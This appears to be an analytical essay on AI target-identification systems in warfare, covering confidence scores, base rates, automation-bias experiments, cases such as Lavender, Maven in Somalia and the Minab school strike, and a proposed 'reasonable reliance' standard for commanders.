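Here zᵢ is the network's raw output for label i, and the sum covers all the network's labels. Suppose the labels are launcher, tank and bus, and the raw outputs for a photograph are 4, 1 and 0. The launcher gets about 94%, and the other two share the rest. The scores always add up to 100%, even if none of the labels is right. A drilling rig could score 94% as a launcher because the network has no label for drilling rigs.

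Klonowska found that armed forces struggle to implement and interpret confidence scores and that users are often frustrated. One section of her thesis is titled "Just Tell Me if it's Right". A soldier who reads "78%" can do little with it without knowing which images the developers used for testing and how the model performs in conditions like those the soldier faces.

Some forces are experimenting with preset confidence thresholds. For example, the software might display only detections that score above 80%, so that users no longer have to interpret the numbers. Klonowska writes that the purpose is to reduce rejection of the system. In the Asser Institute's *The calls for ‘human judgement’ in AI warfare* (2025), she describes "trust calibration" projects that similarly aim to ensure that decision-makers adopt the technology.

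A threshold could protect civilians by removing weak detections that someone might have acted on. But the setting users prefer may not be the one a lawyer would choose. A high threshold hides real launchers along with false alarms, and users who see only the detections that passed may treat them all as equally certain.

A threshold that works well in one place can also fail in another. In an invented example, not taken from Klonowska's research, a detector at its preset threshold finds 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. In a district where 200 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, it flags 180 launchers and 40 other vehicles, so 82% of its alerts are right. If the force then moves to a district where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the detector flags 18 launchers and 49 other vehicles, and only 27% of its alerts are right.

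The software has not changed, and it is just as good at telling launchers from other vehicles. It flags 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles, so each alert multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 18. An alert raises those odds from 1:4 to 4.5:1 in the first district, but from 1:49 to only about 1:2.7 in the second. An engineer who monitored only overall accuracy would see no problem, because it rises slightly, from 94% to almost 95%, in the second district, where nearly all vehicles are ordinary ones that the detector usually gets right.

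If the developers had adjusted the software to the first district so that each alert showed a score of 82%, alerts in the second would still show 82%. The developers could correct the score if they knew how many launchers the enemy had in the second district, but that may be what the force is trying to find out.

Even a score that was right in both districts would not show that a target is lawful. Klonowska told the Asser Institute that confidence in international law might mean near-certainty that a target is lawful, whereas a machine-learning score estimates whether an object is, say, a tank. A tank on display outside a museum might score 99% without being a lawful target.

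The presumption of civilian status applies when the person making the decision is in doubt, and that person may have evidence besides the confidence score. An officer could seriously doubt a 95% detection if a patrol had just reported a fuel lorry in the same spot, but might have few doubts about a 60% detection that two reliable sources had confirmed. Klonowska therefore cautions that scores do not translate directly into legal doubt. Without an understanding of the system in its context, they do not reliably indicate how certain the decision-maker is or whether the attack is lawful.

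### Would better models change the findings?

Klonowska finished her interviews in August 2024, and military AI has changed a great deal since. Defense One (2026) reported in September that a government system now runs frontier AI, the most capable models available. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with detected targets already marked. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* describes reports that AI helped US forces identify and prioritise around 1,000 targets in 24 hours in Iran in March 2026. That same month, Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that "these systems are not advanced; the aspirations are", which is out of date as a general verdict.

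It would be a mistake to discard all her findings for that reason, or to apply them to every new system. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), which uses military technology as its main example, argues that people should specify which systems they are discussing. What officers said about an image classifier in 2023 may not apply to a language model that drafts plans for an attack.

Some of the problems come from weak models. Better ones should miss fewer vehicles in the rain and produce fewer false alarms that annoy users. In the invented example, if a detector found 99% of launchers and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of other vehicles, about 80% of its alerts in the second district would be correct, up from 27%. An improvement like that might remove many complaints about confidence scores.

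But the enemy can still change the conditions. If only 2 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, the better detector's alerts would be right only 28% of the time. This could happen simply because a campaign was going well, since launchers become much rarer among the traffic as they are destroyed.

Better models still depend on data and on people's choices. In *War Machine Learning*, a Finnish dissertation on military AI, including computer vision and generative models, Vasankari (2026) identifies the data ecosystem as the main constraint on progress. If developers label clerks as operatives, a stronger model may become better at finding clerks. Someone still has to decide what a dashboard leaves out and where to set a threshold. Each time a force adopts a better model, it has to start testing again.

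A more capable model may even fail in new ways. Kwik imagines officers under pressure typing hurried requests to a language model that advises on targets. The model has learned to infer urgency from the way people write, so it puts speed ahead of accuracy and misidentifies civilians as targets. A cruder program would have handled calm and hurried requests the same way.

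## Whether people can overrule the system, and what human control should require

Klonowska doubts that officers reliably catch errors from wrong labels and badly chosen thresholds before a strike. She told the University of Amsterdam that getting people to override a system when it fails "has proven to be very difficult", because AI strongly influences operators and the right amount of trust depends on the person and the circumstances.

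Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Klonowska told the Asser Institute that people know humans make mistakes but often take software to be objective. Speed makes this worse, since an officer with a minute per target cannot check much. Klonowska argues that even if tests show a system is reliable, the results go out of date, so officers need some idea of how it reaches its predictions to foresee when it will fail.

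Armed forces also have a motive not to encourage doubt. Klonowska thinks a state that buys AI to act faster is unlikely to add procedures that slow it down. The "trust calibration" projects she describes are meant to minimise user rejection. The term usually means matching trust to reliability, which is how she uses it in the Amsterdam interview. The two aims can conflict. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a user who accepts all 100 outputs lets through ten errors, but would count as a success in a project that measured only rejections.

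### What the experiments found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which Klonowska cites, Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to AI. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

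People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But changing an answer is not necessarily automation bias, because the new answer may be right. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

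The original participants were also civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 of the original participants, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

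These percentages understate the risk because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for their better practice scores and greater knowledge of AI. Still, the civilians had taken part in 2022, and the cadets were students who had not yet commanded anyone in combat.

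Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that under-trust was much more common than over-trust. These figures look too high. Each cadet completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier trials with advice. The comparison includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers describe limiting the comparison to advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals are not consistent with that filter. Some cadets surely did reject good advice, but we can't tell how many from the 44.4% figure.

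Trusting a system too little can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In 2003, by contrast, faulty automated identification by Patriot missile systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Training officers only to distrust software might prevent accidents like those in 2003 but lead crews to reject correct information, as the Vincennes crew did.

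The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested, against 4.6% otherwise. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible use of the information they had. But an officer in the field could also rely on an inaccurate description if engineers had retrained a model and nobody had updated the account of its testing.

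Participants in the experiment also had the advantage, which officers often lack, of making up their own minds before they saw the advice. In the systems Klonowska studies, the software usually selects the image and labels the vehicle before the officer looks. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software raised no alert. An officer could easily make that error when a dashboard shows an empty patch of sea. The cadets' results are good evidence against the claim that trained people cannot resist bad advice, but they show little about people who see only what the software has selected.

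More accurate software might even make people less watchful, because an officer who has seen many correct labels has little reason to suspect the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### Lavender, the Gospel and the 20 seconds

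The debate about Lavender and the Gospel centred on how much time people had to consider each target. +972 Magazine quoted a source who said that, early in the war, people spent as little as "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing. Israel's forces did not disclose how long their reviews took, and Klonowska noted in her June 2024 survey for the Lieber Institute that, without this information, experts had offered different interpretations.

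Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan replied that the software performs only the first step, after which operational, legal and intelligence authorities separately examine and approve the target. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the crucial decision was how much uncertainty to tolerate, and commanders made it before any name appeared on a screen.

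Further approvals protect civilians only if the reviewers have different evidence. If a lawyer, an intelligence officer and a commander all rely on the same label, which the software derived from phone records, the second and third approvals add little protection. A reviewer who looks at fresh footage or consults a separate source is much more likely to notice that the label is wrong. Mimran and his co-authors said that Israeli commanders can always disregard a recommendation, though Mimran acknowledged elsewhere that commanders are more likely to accept one under pressure.

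Klonowska divided the experts into human-centred and technology-centred critics. The human-centred critics started by asking whether people had fulfilled their legal duties, with or without AI. For example, Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argued that nobody can take the required precautions without time to investigate a target, whatever tools they use. The technology-centred critics started by asking what the software changes. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, for instance, argued that systems built for speed and scale will always make restraint difficult.

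Klonowska wants more technology-centred research. She argues that lawyers who treat AI as a mere replacement for a person doing the same task may assume that the choice of tool doesn't affect the outcome. The 20-second report shows why both approaches are needed. A commander could demand 20-second reviews of a handwritten list, and those reviews would be just as inadequate. But software can produce targets much faster than people can write lists, fast enough to make such short reviews seem necessary.

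### Somalia, Barisha and Minab

Evidence from real operations is harder to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, looked at Somalia after US forces introduced Project Maven there in December 2017. Maven's computer vision models searched drone footage and other data for possible targets.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports figures from a version of the investigation in The Intercept. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about two-thirds of the increase matches the larger number of strikes and the rest reflects more deaths per strike.

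Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let people lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either decision could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. Bot Mutiny quotes the investigators' admission that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures cannot show whether Maven increased or reduced civilian deaths. Because of the same secrecy, its supporters have no public evidence that it made the strikes more precise.

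In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, reports that the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. A human decided to attack the vehicle, but might never have considered it without the software.

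The causes of the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 are also disputed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that more than 170 people died, most of them children. According to a preliminary US assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. The school had also ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was human error and probably not new technology. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that human error was the key factor.

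Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* doubts that the two can be separated, because targeting systems affect how armed forces process intelligence. If the preliminary assessment is right, people failed to update the maps, software helped turn an old entry into a target, and reviewers didn't notice. A better model would have helped only if it had checked the maps against newer information.

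### What reasonable reliance asks of a commander

Klonowska demands that commanders question whether to rely on a system in the situation at hand, a requirement she calls "reasonable reliance." She considers managing the system's uncertainties a vital part of their job.

Klonowska recognises how hard it is to contest and verify every output, so much of the checking has to happen earlier. Before asking whether a particular label is correct, a commander has to ask whether the system's labels can be trusted in the current conditions, which requires some knowledge of its weaknesses. She told the University of Amsterdam that if AI doesn't properly identify targets in the rain, "we need to know that". Her other remarks suggest further questions, such as what the developers designed the system to do, whether engineers have changed it since the last proper test, and whether the enemy has adopted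 new tactics or tried to fool it.

A commander planning to bomb a weapons factory next week has time to investigate. Dynamic targeting, in which forces attack targets that emerge during an operation, is harder. The commander at Barisha faced a moving vehicle during a raid. Klonowska discusses dynamic targeting in her thesis as part of the question of when constrained deliberation becomes unlawful. A sensible answer would distinguish between the decision to attack and the earlier decision to trust the system in such attacks. A commander may have only two minutes to decide about the vehicle, but could have decided days earlier that vehicles detected at night need confirmation from another source. If nobody considered this beforehand, a lack of time during the raid is a weaker excuse.

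Klonowska also considers legal disincentives to reject AI outputs. Suppose a system identifies a launcher and the commander refuses to strike. If the launcher then fires on a town, the record shows that the commander ignored a correct warning. If the commander instead accepts the recommendation and the target turns out to be a crane lorry, the same record makes the error look like an honest mistake. A standard that examined only rejections would push commanders towards agreement, whereas reasonable reliance would also examine the grounds for accepting the advice.

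Commanders cannot do this alone, and Klonowska's thesis includes measures to support them. Her interviews suggest that designers could also help through their choice of model. She told the Asser Institute that this choice affects both accuracy and how well people can understand the model's predictions, and that accuracy may matter more legally in some applications and traceability in others. A program that suggests where a drone should look next could be acceptable even if it is hard to interpret, but one that identifies a person as a target should let an investigator reconstruct why that person was identified.

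An explanation on the screen will not necessarily help. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, while the most effective designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. One way to do this would be to ask analysts for their own identification before showing them the software's, as the experiment did. Armed forces that bought the software to save time would have to give analysts more time, pay for extra staff, and tell commanders about each change to the model and its test results.

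### Approval, control and reliance

An officer who approves a target satisfies a human-in-the-loop rule whether the review takes 20 seconds or an hour. Klonowska refers in her thesis to the "fiction" of the human in the loop. Witnesses raised a similar concern before Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

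Whether reliance is reasonable depends on why the officer approved the strike. A formally authorised strike could fail this standard if the officer knew that the system performed badly in such conditions. The standard could also allow an officer to accept a well-tested system's output without repeating all of its analysis.

Meaningful human control is harder to compare because diplomats and scholars disagree about what it requires. The term generally concerns whether people have enough influence over the use of force. Klonowska does not define it in her thesis summary or in her survey of the Gaza debate, and the survey mentions it only in reporting another scholar's view, Agenjo's, that very short reviews undermine it. A commander with full control over a weapon and every opportunity to stop a strike might still rely on an outdated map, which would be a failure of reliance.

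A treaty on autonomous weapons might not help with systems that only advise. States at a UN conference in November 2026 were deciding whether to start negotiating one. Bot Mutiny reports that the treaty would leave out target identification systems such as Maven, because the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

### Vague duties and hidden flaws

The existing targeting rules are also open-ended, so vagueness alone is not a reason to reject a "reasonable" standard, though a critic could say it is too vague to enforce. Some cases would be easy. A commander who had read that a model failed in the rain and still relied on it to order a strike during a storm would have little defence. But courts and armies have much less experience of judging whether a commander should have relied on a recently retrained model than of judging whether a commander should have believed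 a scout.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than vague wording. If investigators do not know whether a strike used AI, they cannot assess whether the commander relied on it reasonably. Even a precise rule would be difficult to enforce without records of which version of the system produced the recommendation, what the officer saw and what the latest tests had found.

The standard might also make commanders answerable for flaws they cannot see. Questioning at headquarters would not reveal that a developer had labelled clerks as fighters two years earlier. It would be unfair to blame a commander for that, and the reasonable commander standard already gives some protection. But if ignorance always excused commanders, armed forces would have a reason to tell them as little as possible.

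The fairest version would judge commanders by the questions they asked and by what they did when nobody could answer them. A commander who could not get test results for a new version might still use its alerts to decide where to send a drone, but would need other evidence before ordering an attack, even though a real launcher might escape in the meantime. Those higher up who bought and approved the system are responsible for the hidden flaw itself. Similarly, when procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to decisions by senior leaders, because an operator who follows such an order is not showing automation bias.

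Klonowska may be able to make the standard more specific through the Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare, which she manages. In April 2025 she told the Asser Institute that she had recently joined the project to facilitate the drafting and oversee the schedule. Expert manuals do not bind states, but military lawyers consult them. This one, which the Lieber Institute lists among its research projects, is meant to clarify how existing law applies to different uses of AI and to identify where its application remains unclear. It could address, for instance, whether a commander may rely on a model that engineers updated the night before.
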